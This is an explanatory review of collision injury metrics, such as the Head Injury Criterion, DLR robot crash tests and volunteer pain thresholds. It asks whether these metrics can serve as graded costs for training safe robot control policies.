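# Injury Metrics from Robot Crash Tests as Costs for Learned Robot Policies

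## Basic concepts of collision injury and robot training costs

An injury metric is a measurable quantity of a collision, such as peak force or head acceleration, that engineers use to predict pain or injury. Robotics researchers took some of these metrics from car crash testing and obtained others by striking dummies, volunteers and animal tissue with robots or pendulums. The results help engineers decide how fast a robot may move beside a worker. A different branch of robotics trains learned policies, which are control rules (usually neural networks) that map observations to robot actions. The training needs a numerical score for what the robot does, and an injury metric could enter that score as a graded cost, a penalty that grows with the severity of an event.

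### A robot arm strikes a forearm

For *Trk robota s človekom* ("Collision of a robot with a human"), Povše, Koritnik and colleagues (2010) had a small industrial robot in Ljubljana strike five men on the forearm, midway between wrist and elbow. The robot hit each man 15 times with a flat-faced tool and 15 times with a straight-edged one. After each blow, the man rated his pain on an on-screen slider from 0 (no pain) to 100 (unbearable pain). The team left out a third, pointed tool because they considered it too dangerous after preliminary trials on one of the researchers. The robot braked on contact, with the aim of stopping 10, 20 or 30 mm below the original surface of the skin. At the hardest setting, the tool met the arm at about 0.55 m/s and stopped about 0.11 seconds later, according to the constant-braking formulas that Uršič, Povše and colleagues (2010) applied to tests in the same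 laboratory in *Modelling the human-robot impact*. The highest pain rating was 30 for the flat tool, which is mild on the team's scale, and 44 for the edged tool, which is moderate.

Force, in newtons, is how hard the tool pushes at a given instant. It stayed below about 50 N in the recordings for both tools, so peak force does little to explain why the edge hurt more. Pressure is force divided by contact area, and an edge concentrates the same force on less skin. Impulse is force added up over the time of contact. It equals the momentum transferred to the arm, so it is a fair guide to how fast a body part flies back. It is a poor guide to what happens to the skin under the tool, because a long, soft shove and a short, hard knock can have the same impulse.

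Energy here is the work done in squeezing the tissue, calculated by adding up force over distance. Povše and colleagues divided this energy by the contact area, which they measured from the print that an inked tool left on the skin. Energy density reached 0.09 J/cm² with the flat tool and 0.375 J/cm² with the edge. Pain ratings rose with energy density, more clearly for the edged tool (a rank correlation of 0.67) than for the flat one (0.31). The team considered both correlations adequate, though 0.31 is weak. The study also tested only five men, struck on one body part, so it cannot show which quantity predicts pain in general.

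Specialists have not settled on one measure of collision injury. The current standards use peak force and peak pressure. *On Peak and Integral Criteria to Assess Physical Contact in Human-Robot-Collaboration (HRC)* (Clever, Byner and colleagues, 2022), from the robot manufacturer ABB, instead proposed quantities summed over the whole contact, including the flow of energy per unit area. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that forensic scientists regard energy density as a cause of contusion, which gives these quantities some support. For the head, many researchers have used the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a crash-test score computed from the head's acceleration over a short time window.

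### Brief or sustained, free or clamped, blunt or sharp

The forearm blows were transient contacts, brief impacts after which the body part can recoil. Quasi-static contact is slow or sustained pressing, typically with the body part trapped. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that a single accident can contain both, with a knock followed by a push or a crush if the robot keeps moving. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization with force and pressure limits for each body region, sets the boundary between the two at 0.5 seconds. It permits at least twice as much force or pressure in a transient contact as in a quasi-static one, on the ground that tissue tolerates short loads better.

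Whether the body part can move away matters at least as much as the duration. A forearm is clamped when something behind it, such as a table top, holds it in place. Uršič and colleagues expected their small robot to cause at most skin and muscle damage to a free arm, but possibly a fracture if the arm was clamped. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) distinguishes between free impacts, impacts against a fully or partly trapped body part, clamping between the robot's own links, and secondary impacts, in which the person then hits something else. It also cites a 2004 report by the United Auto Workers, an American trade union, which indicates that most robot injuries involve clamping.

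A metric that covers only the first contact leaves out injuries from secondary impacts. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) describes dummy tests with service robots and personal mobility devices in which the analysis predicted severe head injuries from the fall to the ground after the collision.

For sharper surfaces, the relevant quantity is pressure rather than total force. The German accident insurers' association, DGUV (2019), explains that pressure limits serve to assess semi-sharp robot surfaces, where the total force could look harmless. Zanella and colleagues note that a gripper or a sharp workpiece can reduce the contact area and, with it, the force that a person can safely take. An arm that is acceptable when holding a sponge may therefore be unacceptable when holding a screwdriver at the same speed.

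### Effective mass

Effective mass is how heavy an object acts when pushed at a particular point in a particular direction. For example, a light push near the handle opens a heavy door, but the same push near the hinge barely moves it, as if the door were several times heavier. A push along the door's surface towards the hinge does not move it at all. A robot arm resembles a chain of such doors, so its effective mass depends on its posture, which link makes contact, and the direction of travel.

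Parts of the human body also have effective masses. Zanella and colleagues give the anatomical mass of an average man's forearm as about 1.4 kg, but ISO/TS 15066 uses an effective mass of 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with the forearm. The thigh has an anatomical mass of about 9.8 kg but an effective mass of 75 kg, that of the whole body, because a standing person's leg is not free to recoil. A clamped body part behaves as though its effective mass were infinite. The closing speed and the effective masses of the robot and body part determine how much energy goes into deforming tissue. The ISO documents calculate this energy by treating the robot and body part as two masses joined by a spring.

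### Pain and injury

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* defines the pain threshold as the point where a rising sense of pressure first becomes pain. This threshold varies between people, and in the same person from one time to another. Injury means tissue damage. Researchers at Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German institute, studied pain and injury separately by striking volunteers with a pendulum. In the pain study, they raised the speed until the blow hurt, and volunteers rested for seconds between blows. In the injury study, they raised it until the blow left a bruise or swelling, and volunteers rested for more than a week between blows.

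Pain usually begins at a lower impact level than injury. The hardest blows in the Ljubljana tests carried about 15% of the 2.52 J/cm² that Povše and colleagues cite as the threshold for soft-tissue injury, and some of them already caused moderate pain. The team concluded that pain should be the stricter criterion for designing a shared workplace. Michael Liebschner, a biomechanics specialist, objected in *Robot arm punches human to obey Asimov’s rules*, telling Marks that "pain is very subjective" and that injury is what one wants to prevent. The Slovenian team has the better case for a factory that must never hurt its workers. The objection is stronger when someone has to rank bad outcomes, because a pain threshold marks where harm begins but does not show how much worse a blow at three times the threshold would be.

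### Which collisions occur around humanoid robots

Legged robots can cause more severe accidents than a forearm blow from a fixed arm. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 events between people and humanoids into twelve accident modes. Falls of the robot onto a person made up 14.3% of events, strikes with the arm or torso 11.9%, crushing or pinching during object handovers 9.5%, and contact with a swinging leg 7.9%.

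These figures are not accident rates. Wen drew the events from 48 research publications, 15 public reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, and coded them with one hired annotator. Spectacular falls may well be easier to find on video than pinched fingers, and nobody knows how many hours the robots ran without incident. Several modes involve no impact, such as startling a person (6.3%) or a control or power fault (5.6%). The list still shows what an injury metric would have to cover. An arm strike is usually a transient contact with a free body part. A pinch at handover is closer to quasi-static clamping, and a falling humanoid may combine a heavy impact with pinning the person to the floor.

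### Reward, cost and budget

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts step by step, usually in a simulator. At step $t$ it receives a description of the situation, the state $s_t$, and outputs an action $a_t$. The simulator returns a reward $r$, such as one for bringing the gripper closer to a cup. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more probable. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. This procedure does not discourage the robot from hitting someone on the way to the cup unless the collision delays the task.

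A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ for undesired events and a budget $d$. The policy $\pi$ should earn as much reward as possible while its expected discounted cost stays at or below the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over many runs of the policy. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated test tasks, call this bound on expected cost the most widely adopted approach in safe reinforcement learning. Researchers have also applied it to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot motions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes one such method, SafeVLA, in which each kind of cost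 has its own budget. In principle, blows to the head and blows to the hand could have separate budgets.

The simpler alternative is to train on $r - \lambda c$, where the designer picks the penalty weight $\lambda$ in advance. This weight is hard to pick. In one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), a weight of 1 gave policies with very high costs, while a weight of 5 gave policies that never learned to earn any reward. More tuning does not always help. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints, proves that for some constrained problems no fixed weight leads to the solution. A fixed penalty also sets no limit on the cost, so enough reward can outweigh any finite cost.

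Many constrained methods still use a penalty but adjust its weight during training. The designer chooses a tolerable level of cost, and the algorithm searches for the weight that achieves it. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for VLAs, sets this budget at 0.2. After each batch of trial runs, the algorithm raises the weight if the average cost exceeded 0.2 and lowers it otherwise.

However, the budget applies to an average, and Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, criticise such methods for leaving occasional but critical violations. Without discounting, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every run meets a budget of 1, and so does a policy that incurs no cost in 99 runs and a cost of 100 in one. If the costs measured bodily harm, the first policy would slightly bruise someone in every run, while the second would occasionally break a bone.

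### Costs that only record whether a collision happened

Most collision costs do not capture even that difference. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to dodge obstacles, for use in surroundings that include human workers. Their collision cost is 1 if the robot's body collides and 0 otherwise. A second cost is 1 whenever the end of the arm moves faster than 0.5 m/s, so 0.6 m/s and 2 m/s count the same. This is a reasonable choice for a system meant to avoid all unplanned contact, and it requires no model of the human body.

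The benchmarks' collision costs also leave out how hard the contact is. In CRAX, collision with a solid obstacle carries a yes/no cost, although some other costs, such as the one for rising above a height limit, grow with the size of the violation. Tomilin and colleagues count a policy as safe if its total cost per run averages less than 25. With a cost of 1 for each step in collision, a policy could spend 24 steps of every run in contact and pass, whether it brushed the obstacle or rammed it. In SafeDojo, the cost is the predicted probability of contact at each step, which is graded but doesn't measure how hard the contact would be. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, also object that the cost is almost always zero until a collision has begun.

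Some costs are graded by severity. For emergency steering in cars, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses a cost that is zero in safe states, rises continuously outside them and levels off at 1. The paper explains that a yes/no indicator would discard information about severity. The cost measures severity by how far the car has strayed from the states it can safely recover from, and does not account for human tissue.

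Crash tests and volunteer studies have produced metrics that describe what a collision does to human tissue. These metrics were developed to certify machines, which involves measuring one robot with real instruments and checking the result against a limit. Training requires a value for every contact in millions of simulated steps, including contacts far more severe than an ethics committee would allow in a volunteer study. Can the same metrics be used to train a policy?

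## Head injury criteria and the DLR crash tests

The Head Injury Criterion was the first crash-test metric that robotics researchers adopted. Car engineers had long used it to judge whether a crash would cause a serious head injury, and in 2004 two robotics groups applied it to blows from robot arms. Crash tests by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) showed that its value stays very low at the speeds at which most robots work near people, even for some blows that could break bones. This limits its usefulness as a graded cost, even though it reduces a whole collision to one number that rises with severity.

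### How the HIC is calculated

The calculation starts from the acceleration of the head, $a(t)$, expressed in multiples of $g$, the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, in *Injury Evaluation of Human-Robot Impacts*, give the version that limits the time window to 36 milliseconds:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\max_{t_1,\,t_2}\;(t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\frac{a(t)}{g}\,dt\right]^{2.5},\qquad t_2-t_1\le 36\ \text{ms}$$

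The expression in square brackets is the mean acceleration between $t_1$ and $t_2$. Software calculates the score for every permitted window and keeps the highest. Suppose the head accelerates at a constant 50 g for 5 ms. A window that covers exactly those 5 ms gives 0.005 × 50^2.5, or about 88. A 10 ms window would halve the mean to 25 g and give only 31, so the HIC of this blow is 88. Doubling the blow's duration would double the score, but doubling its acceleration would multiply it by 5.7.

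Engineers relate such scores to injuries using the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which has seven levels, including 0 (none), 1 (minor), 3 (serious) and 6 (fatal). The levels are ranks, so a level 4 injury is not twice as bad as a level 2 injury. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger) equates a HIC of 650 with a 5% risk of an injury at level 3 or above, and a HIC of 1,000 with a 20% risk. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, rates the injury level as very low when the HIC is below 650. The US programme uses a 15 ms window and a threshold of 700. Jadallah (2023) reported scores of 217 and 230 in one of the US programme's tests.

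The exponent makes the HIC very sensitive to the unit of acceleration. The two groups that introduced the HIC to robotics in 2004 entered acceleration in m/s² instead of g, as Haddadin and colleagues later pointed out. That mistake multiplies the score by 9.81^2.5, or about 300, and would turn the harmless-looking 88 in the example into more than 26,000.

### Robots against a dummy head

*Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) reports tests of DLR's own lightweight arm at the crash-test centre of the German Automobile Club (ADAC). These first tests were limited to unexpected frontal blows with a rigid surface and excluded sharp edges. The 14 kg arm had a reach of 1.1 m and an effective mass of about 4 kg in the chosen posture. It carried a 1 kg impactor fitted with force and acceleration sensors. The team drove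 the arm at 0.2 to 2.0 m/s into a Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal car crashes, whose instruments took 20,000 readings per second.

The ADAC calculated metrics for the head, neck and chest, and all of them fell in the lowest quarter of Euro NCAP's best category. The team's simulations of the head impact at 2 m/s gave a HIC of 28.8. The robot then hit a volunteer on the head at up to 1.5 m/s and on the chest, abdomen and shoulder at up to 2.7 m/s, without causing injury.

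The head impacts were over within 6 to 10 ms, before the torque in the arm's joints had risen much. Haddadin and colleagues tried several ways of making the arm react to a collision, including one triggered directly by the accelerometer on the impactor. None of them changed the injury metrics, because the motors could not remove the arm's kinetic energy fast enough. Softer joints did not help in simulation either, although the team considered soft padding effective. A learned policy would face the same limit in a hard blow to the head, so it would have to reduce the danger before contact by slowing down or changing posture.

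The next tests used three KUKA industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg. Since an impact at a certified facility could cost up to 1,000 euros, the team built a simplified head that reproduced the readings of the Hybrid III. At up to 2 m/s, all three robots scored far below 650. The smallest scored even lower than the lightweight arm because its tool was on a breakaway flange, so only 1.4 kg took part in the impact. The 2,350 kg robot reached a HIC of 135 at 2.9 m/s. At 3.7 m/s, its top speed in that posture, it reached 246, about as high as the car crash in Jadallah's test. Haddadin and colleagues estimated the risk of a level 3 or higher injury at 1.2% for the slower impact and 3.6% for the faster one.

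In 2009 the team repeated the heavy-robot tests with a real Hybrid III at the ADAC. *The “DLR Crash Report”*, by Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, shows that the scores matched those from the simplified head up to 2 m/s. One impact did slightly exceed the 650 threshold, when the 235 kg robot struck at 4.2 m/s. KUKA helped fund this work and sold a commercial version of the DLR arm, so it had an interest in the outcome, but using the car industry's standard dummy and test facility makes the measurements more credible.

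### Why speed matters more than mass

The 2,350 kg robot scored about the same as the 235 kg robot at equal speed. A simple model explains why. It treats the robot and the head as two masses, $m_R$ and $m_H$, that meet at relative speed $v$ with a spring of stiffness $K$ between them. These are effective masses, and the spring stands for the give in the skin and bone at the contact point. As the spring compresses and rebounds, the head's acceleration follows half a sine wave:

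$$a(t)=\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v\,\omega\sin(\omega t),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{\frac{K\,(m_R+m_H)}{m_R\,m_H}}$$

Putting this curve into the definition of the HIC leaves one unknown, the best time window, which turns out to be the middle two-thirds of the contact. The result is the closed formula that Gao and Wampler published in 2009:

$$\mathrm{HIC}=\frac{1.303}{g^{5/2}}\left(\frac{K}{m_H}\right)^{3/4}\left(\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\right)^{7/4}v^{5/2}$$

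The robot's mass appears only in the fraction $m_R/(m_R+m_H)$, which can never exceed 1. For a head of 4.5 kg, a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg produces about 27% of the highest possible HIC at a given speed. The 235 kg robot had an effective mass of 67 kg in the tests, which gives 89%. The 2,350 kg robot had an effective mass of 1,870 kg, but this 28-fold increase adds only about 10 percentage points. The DLR team compared the extreme case, an infinitely heavy robot, to running into a rigid wall. At 2 m/s, the two collisions deliver much the same blow to the head.

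The HIC has no such ceiling as speed increases, and doubling the speed multiplies it by 5.7. The formula predicts that the largest robot's score should rise from 135 at 2.9 m/s to 248 at 3.7 m/s, and the team measured 246. The formula is less accurate for the 235 kg robot, whose score at 4.2 m/s was roughly twice what the same scaling predicts. This may be because a real contact stiffens as it is compressed, which a simple spring does not. The two results also came from different test heads.

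The team showed the importance of speed by having the 2,350 kg robot kick a football at full joint speed. The ball landed about 2 m away, and a person had to kick very gently to match that distance.

### Broken bones at low scores

Haddadin and colleagues concluded that the HIC was not an appropriate measure of injury for robots working with people. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s, and engineers developed the HIC mainly to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones. At 2 m/s almost all injuries are lesser ones, and the HIC barely distinguishes between them.

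A blow just hard enough to break someone's upper jaw would still receive an excellent crash-test score. The upper jaw breaks at a force of about 660 N, and its stiffness is of the order of 100,000 N/m. In the two-mass model, the peak force from a very heavy robot is $v\sqrt{K m_H}$, which comes to about 670 N at 1 m/s for a 4.5 kg head. The same blow has a HIC of about 8, little more than 1% of the Euro NCAP threshold.

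In the DLR simulations, heavy robots could fracture most facial bones at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, while the forehead could withstand impacts up to about 2 m/s. These limits are deliberately cautious, because the team used the highest bone stiffness it found in the literature. With that stiffness, the model predicts a forehead fracture at 10 J of impact energy, whereas drop tests with cadaver heads usually caused no fractures below 50 J. Another study found fractures at 37 J. The team estimated that its limits could be too strict by a factor of about two, but even then fractures would occur at speeds where the HIC is very low.

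A clamped head has to absorb the robot's motion until the brakes or the tissue itself stops the arm, so the mass of the robot matters again. The team simulated impacts at 2 m/s in which each robot braked as hard as it could after contact. Haddadin and colleagues list the forces on the head, and Haddadin and colleagues the effects on the chest:

| Robot | Force on clamped upper jaw | Force on clamped forehead | Compression of clamped chest | AIS level for chest |
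|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR lightweight arm (14 kg) | 1.2 kN, fracture | 3.5 kN, no fracture | 14 mm | 0 |
| KUKA KR3 (54 kg) | 2.2 kN, fracture | 6.9 kN, fracture | 31 mm | 0 |
| KUKA KR6 (235 kg) | 5.1 kN, fracture | 16.3 kN, fracture | 66 mm | 2 |
| KUKA KR500 (2,350 kg) | 23.6 kN, fracture | 86.3 kN, fracture | 228 mm | 6 |

The model no longer holds once a bone has broken, and 228 mm is about the full depth of an adult's chest, so the highest figures are not realistic predictions. They still show that a robot whose free impact is survivable can kill someone standing against a wall. The lightweight arm caused none of the injuries the team investigated at 1 m/s, even with clamping. To illustrate the difference between free and clamped impacts, the team used the 235 kg robot to crack a coconut, which breaks at about the same force as a human forehead.

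The HIC is even less suited to measuring the danger of slow clamping. When a robot arm is almost straight, a large movement of its joints moves the hand only slightly, and the hand can push with enormous force, much as a person can push hardest with nearly straight legs. In theory, even a light robot could break any bone in the face this way, yet the HIC would be close to zero because the head would hardly accelerate. In tests on the dummy's chest, the lightweight arm did less harm than the theory allows. The chest gave way, or the arm reached its torque limit and stopped, and the compression never exceeded 12 mm. Collision detection, which had been useless in the fast impacts, reduced the clamping force considerably because the robot had time to react.

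In the 2009 tests, Haddadin and colleagues also found that the most critical free impacts for heavy robots were blows to the chest, which the HIC does not measure. This was a surprise because researchers had concentrated on the head, which seemed the most fragile part of the body. Contact with the chest lasted more than 150 ms, compared with about 5 ms for the head. The trunk is heavy and slow to move away, so the robot kept compressing the ribs. At about 4 m/s, both of the heavier robots compressed the chest to a potentially lethal degree, and the largest already exceeded the "very low" injury category at 2 m/s.

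The DLR team proposed different measures for different injuries. For the face and skull, it recommended comparing the contact force with the force at which each bone breaks. For the chest, it recommended the compression criterion, which measures how far the chest is pushed in. It suggested energy density for lacerations. The team later built injury data into a controller that limits the robot's speed.

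### The HIC as a training cost

These results are evidence against using the HIC as the main cost for a robot that moves at ordinary speeds. Scaling down from the largest robot's measured score gives a HIC of about 2 at 0.5 m/s, 9 at 1 m/s and 53 at 2 m/s. If the cost is the HIC divided by 650, slowing a blow from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s reduces it by only about 0.01, even though the slower blow could prevent a broken jaw. A policy that earns a reward of 1 for finishing its task would then have almost no incentive to slow down.

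The designer could multiply the cost by 100, and a constrained method that adjusts the penalty weight could have a similar effect. This would enlarge the differences at high speed as well as at low speed. One blow at 4 m/s would still add as much cost as 32 blows at 1 m/s, so a few fast impacts could dominate the average. That weighting may be reasonable for brain injury, but it makes little sense for facial fractures, which a heavy robot can already cause at 1 m/s.

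Rescaling also does not help with slow clamping. A policy trained on the HIC alone could crush a head against a wall with almost no penalty, and it could break ribs with no penalty if the head did not move. Contact force is a more useful signal in these cases. It rises in proportion to speed in a free impact and keeps rising with the robot's mass when the body part is clamped.

### Fast humanoids and the Figure AI complaint

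The DLR team made an exception for robots that compete in sport. A robot that plays football against people would have to move about as fast as they do, and Haddadin and colleagues thought the HIC might be suitable for impacts at such speeds. The same reasoning could apply to a humanoid that swings its limbs quickly or falls over. By the closed formula, a limb with an effective mass of 4 kg would have to strike at nearly 7 m/s to match the score of the 235 kg robot at 4.2 m/s. Gravity alone can produce speeds in that range during a fall. The top of a rigid pole 1.7 m tall moves at about 7 m/s when it hits the ground, although a falling robot would hit a standing person earlier and at a lower speed.

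A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, concerns impacts of this severity. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the suit on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that impacts from the company's robot reached twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel says the company dismissed several safety concerns and proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. OODA Loop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* reports that the company fired him in September 2025, days after what the lawyers call the "most direct and documented safety complaints". Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* describes another allegation, that a robot came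 within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head.

Figure AI says it fired Gruendel for "poor performance" and that it will discredit the allegations in court. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* reported in December 2026 that no trial had yet tested any of the claims.

The alleged forces would lie well outside the flat part of the HIC. In the DLR results, the forehead fractures at roughly 4 kN. Twice that force, 8 kN, would accelerate a free 4.5 kg head at up to about 180 g. If the contact lasted 5 ms, as in the DLR head impacts, the two-mass model would give a HIC of about 900, close to the level that carries a 20% risk of serious injury. For a humanoid capable of such blows, a HIC cost would distinguish dangerous impacts from more dangerous ones. It would still give almost no warning at the much lower speeds where facial bones begin to break, let alone at the ISO pain limits.

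## Pain thresholds measured on volunteers

Crash-test dummies can't measure pain, so researchers in Germany and South Korea pressed or struck about 400 volunteers, in most cases only until it began to hurt. Standards bodies take a single limit for each body site from such tests. The full results are more useful for a graded cost because they show how the share of people in pain rises with force.

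### Slow pressing in Mainz

The University of Mainz completed the best-known of these studies in 2014 for the German accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the team tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 body sites, in three rounds. Of the volunteers, 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. A device called an algometer pressed a plunger into the skin with steadily rising force, and the volunteer stopped it with a switch when it began to hurt. The plunger was an aluminium block with rounded edges and a face 14 mm square. A thin film on the face recorded the pressure.

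At the chewing muscle, the median threshold was 15 N, roughly the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water, and the middle 80% of volunteers had thresholds between 9 and 26 N. At the pad of the non-dominant forefinger, the median was 58 N and the middle 80% ran from 35 to 102 N. At both sites, the top of this range was almost three times the bottom. Peak pressures varied even more, from 34 to 182 N/cm² at the chewing muscle and from 84 to 341 N/cm² at the forefinger pad.

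Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. Most of the variation came from differences between individuals. A later study, *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), supports this because it found that each person's readings were fairly consistent. The researchers pressed each site three times on 11 men. The standard deviation of one man's three readings was typically about 14% of their mean, far less than the differences between people in Mainz.

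### Pendulum blows in Magdeburg and South Korea

The insurers also needed data on blows, because the impact limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional estimates from the literature. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes three studies that Fraunhofer IFF ran in Magdeburg between 2015 and 2019 with 112 volunteers. An experimenter strapped the body part against a rigid support and struck it with a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kg. The speed increased with each blow, up to 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer felt slight pain and said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

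The team began with the arms and legs, and moved on to more delicate sites once those tests had shown that pain came well before severe injury. Physicians ruled out the neck muscle entirely, because a load on the nerves beside it could make a volunteer lose consciousness and fall. That left 28 sites. The team used both the 14 mm block from the Mainz tests and a disc 30 mm across, padded with foam to spread the force. It also ran pressing tests with both probes. The table gives the mean force at which pain began, in newtons:

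| Body site | Pressed, small block | Pressed, padded disc | Struck, small block | Struck, padded disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 47 | 77 | 67 | 116 |
| Chewing muscle | 21 | 31 | 36 | 55 |
| Abdomen | 28 | 43 | 45 | 64 |
| Back of hand (non-dominant) | 45 | 113 | 88 | 207 |
| Forefinger pad (non-dominant) | 56 | 123 | 179 | 306 |
| Thigh | 66 | 120 | 122 | 179 |

The columns come from partly different groups of volunteers, and the first includes only 11 people. Individual results also varied widely around the means, ranging from 46 to 584 N for padded blows to the back of the non-dominant hand. Even so, Behrens and Pliske found that both contact time and contact area clearly affected the threshold at all 28 sites. In their regression model, striking instead of pressing multiplied the threshold by 1.2 to 2.7, depending on the site, and replacing the small block with the padded disc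 multiplied it by 1.3 to 2.7.

For *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a team at Kyung Hee University in South Korea struck 37 men aged 19 to 32 on the upper arm and thigh with a 13 kg pendulum. The team left the body part free to recoil, to mimic a real workplace collision more closely. It used two impactors, a cylinder with a 40 mm radius and a wedge with a 5 mm edge radius. Each series started at 0.8 m/s and rose in steps of 0.1 m/s to at most 2 m/s. It ended when the volunteer reported pain or a sensation that lasted more than 15 minutes.

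Half the men felt pain at the upper arm by 220 N with the cylinder and by 137 N with the wedge. At the thigh, the medians were 274 N and 229 N. The 75th percentile, which standards use, was 272 N for the upper arm and 311 N for the thigh with the cylinder, compared with 115 N and 204 N in the Fraunhofer tests with the padded disc. The corresponding limits in ISO/TS 15066 are higher still, at 300 N and 440 N.

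The Kyung Hee team attributes the gap between the two studies mainly to contact area, since the cylinder spread the force more widely than the disc. Contact area does not explain why the wedge also gave higher figures than the disc, at 168 N and 255 N. Clamping increases the force produced at a given speed, but in theory it should not change the force at which pain begins. The Kyung Hee volunteers were all men, who tend to have higher thresholds, but the Fraunhofer team's statistical model puts the upper-arm figure for men alone at only about 140 N. The twofold difference between these two careful studies of the same muscle has not been fully explained.

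### How contact area changes the threshold

The nervous system responds both to pressure and to the size of the loaded area. Behrens and Pliske explain that signals from pain-sensing nerve endings meet in the spinal cord, where they have to add up to a certain total before the signal passes on. A few strong signals from a small, highly loaded patch can reach that total, and so can many weak signals from a large one. The German insurers' guidance simplifies this into a rule for the highest permissible force $F$ on a contact area $A$:

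$$F(A)=\begin{cases}\hat{p}\,A & \text{if } A\le \hat{A}\\[2pt] \hat{F} & \text{if } A>\hat{A}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad \hat{A}=\frac{\hat{F}}{\hat{p}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the pressure limit and $\hat{F}$ the force limit. For pressing on the forearm muscle, the Fraunhofer data give limits of 60 N/cm² and 100 N. An evenly loaded contact of 1 cm² could therefore carry 60 N. From about 1.7 cm² upwards, the limit would stay at 100 N. Real contacts load the skin unevenly, so an assessor has to check both limits.

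Force alone can be a misleading measure of pain, as two pendulum blows in *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) show. The pendulum had almost the same mass and speed in both. One blow reached 928 N with a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain at 3. The other reached only 292 N but had a peak pressure of 366 N/cm², and the pain was rated 4. The slides do not name the body site, so the comparison is only an illustration.

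The newest experiment suggests that the rule is too simple. Lucas and colleagues pressed aluminium blocks with faces 7, 14 and 24 mm square into six sites on the arm and hand. The rule predicts that the largest block should need at least as much force as the others to cause pain, but the middle one needed the most at every site. Just above the elbow, pain began on average at 20 N with the small block, 64 N with the middle one and 32 N with the large one. After the team numbed the skin with anaesthetic cream, the thresholds for the small and large blocks rose, but the middle block's hardly changed. The team suspects a shift from skin pain to deep-tissue pain but has not established the mechanism. The result comes from 11 men and a hand-cranked device whose operator knew which block was in use, so it needs repeating before anyone discards the rule.

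Pressure is also difficult to measure. Fraunhofer IFF repeated the Mainz pressing tests on its group of 11 and obtained fairly similar forces but much lower peak pressures, especially over soft tissue. The abdominal pressure limit in ISO/TS 15066, based on the Mainz results, is 140 N/cm², but the Fraunhofer results would put it at 40 N/cm². At the chewing muscle, the peak pressure was almost nine times the average pressure under the plunger in the Mainz tests and about three times in the Fraunhofer tests. Such a sharp peak as the one in Mainz seems unlikely in soft flesh. Behrens and Pliske do not believe the Mainz pressures represent real pain thresholds, and they point to similar results from South Korea, where Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 men at 15 body sites for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019).

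Pressure is even harder to measure in blows. The Kyung Hee team discarded all its pressure readings because the film did not cover the whole contact and probably responded too slowly. Force is therefore the safer basis for a cost for now, provided that each threshold is applied only to contacts of a similar shape. Power density, the energy delivered per unit of area and time, might remove that restriction. Behrens and Elkmann reported that injury thresholds expressed as power density did not depend on the impactor's shape, although their analysis was preliminary. This lends some support to the energy-flow measure that Clever and colleagues proposed.

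### Why a blow needs more force than a press

The force of a press builds up over seconds, whereas the blows in the Kyung Hee tests reached peak force in about 30 to 40 milliseconds. Nerve signals have less time to add up during a blow, which may be one reason people tolerate more force from a blow than from a press.

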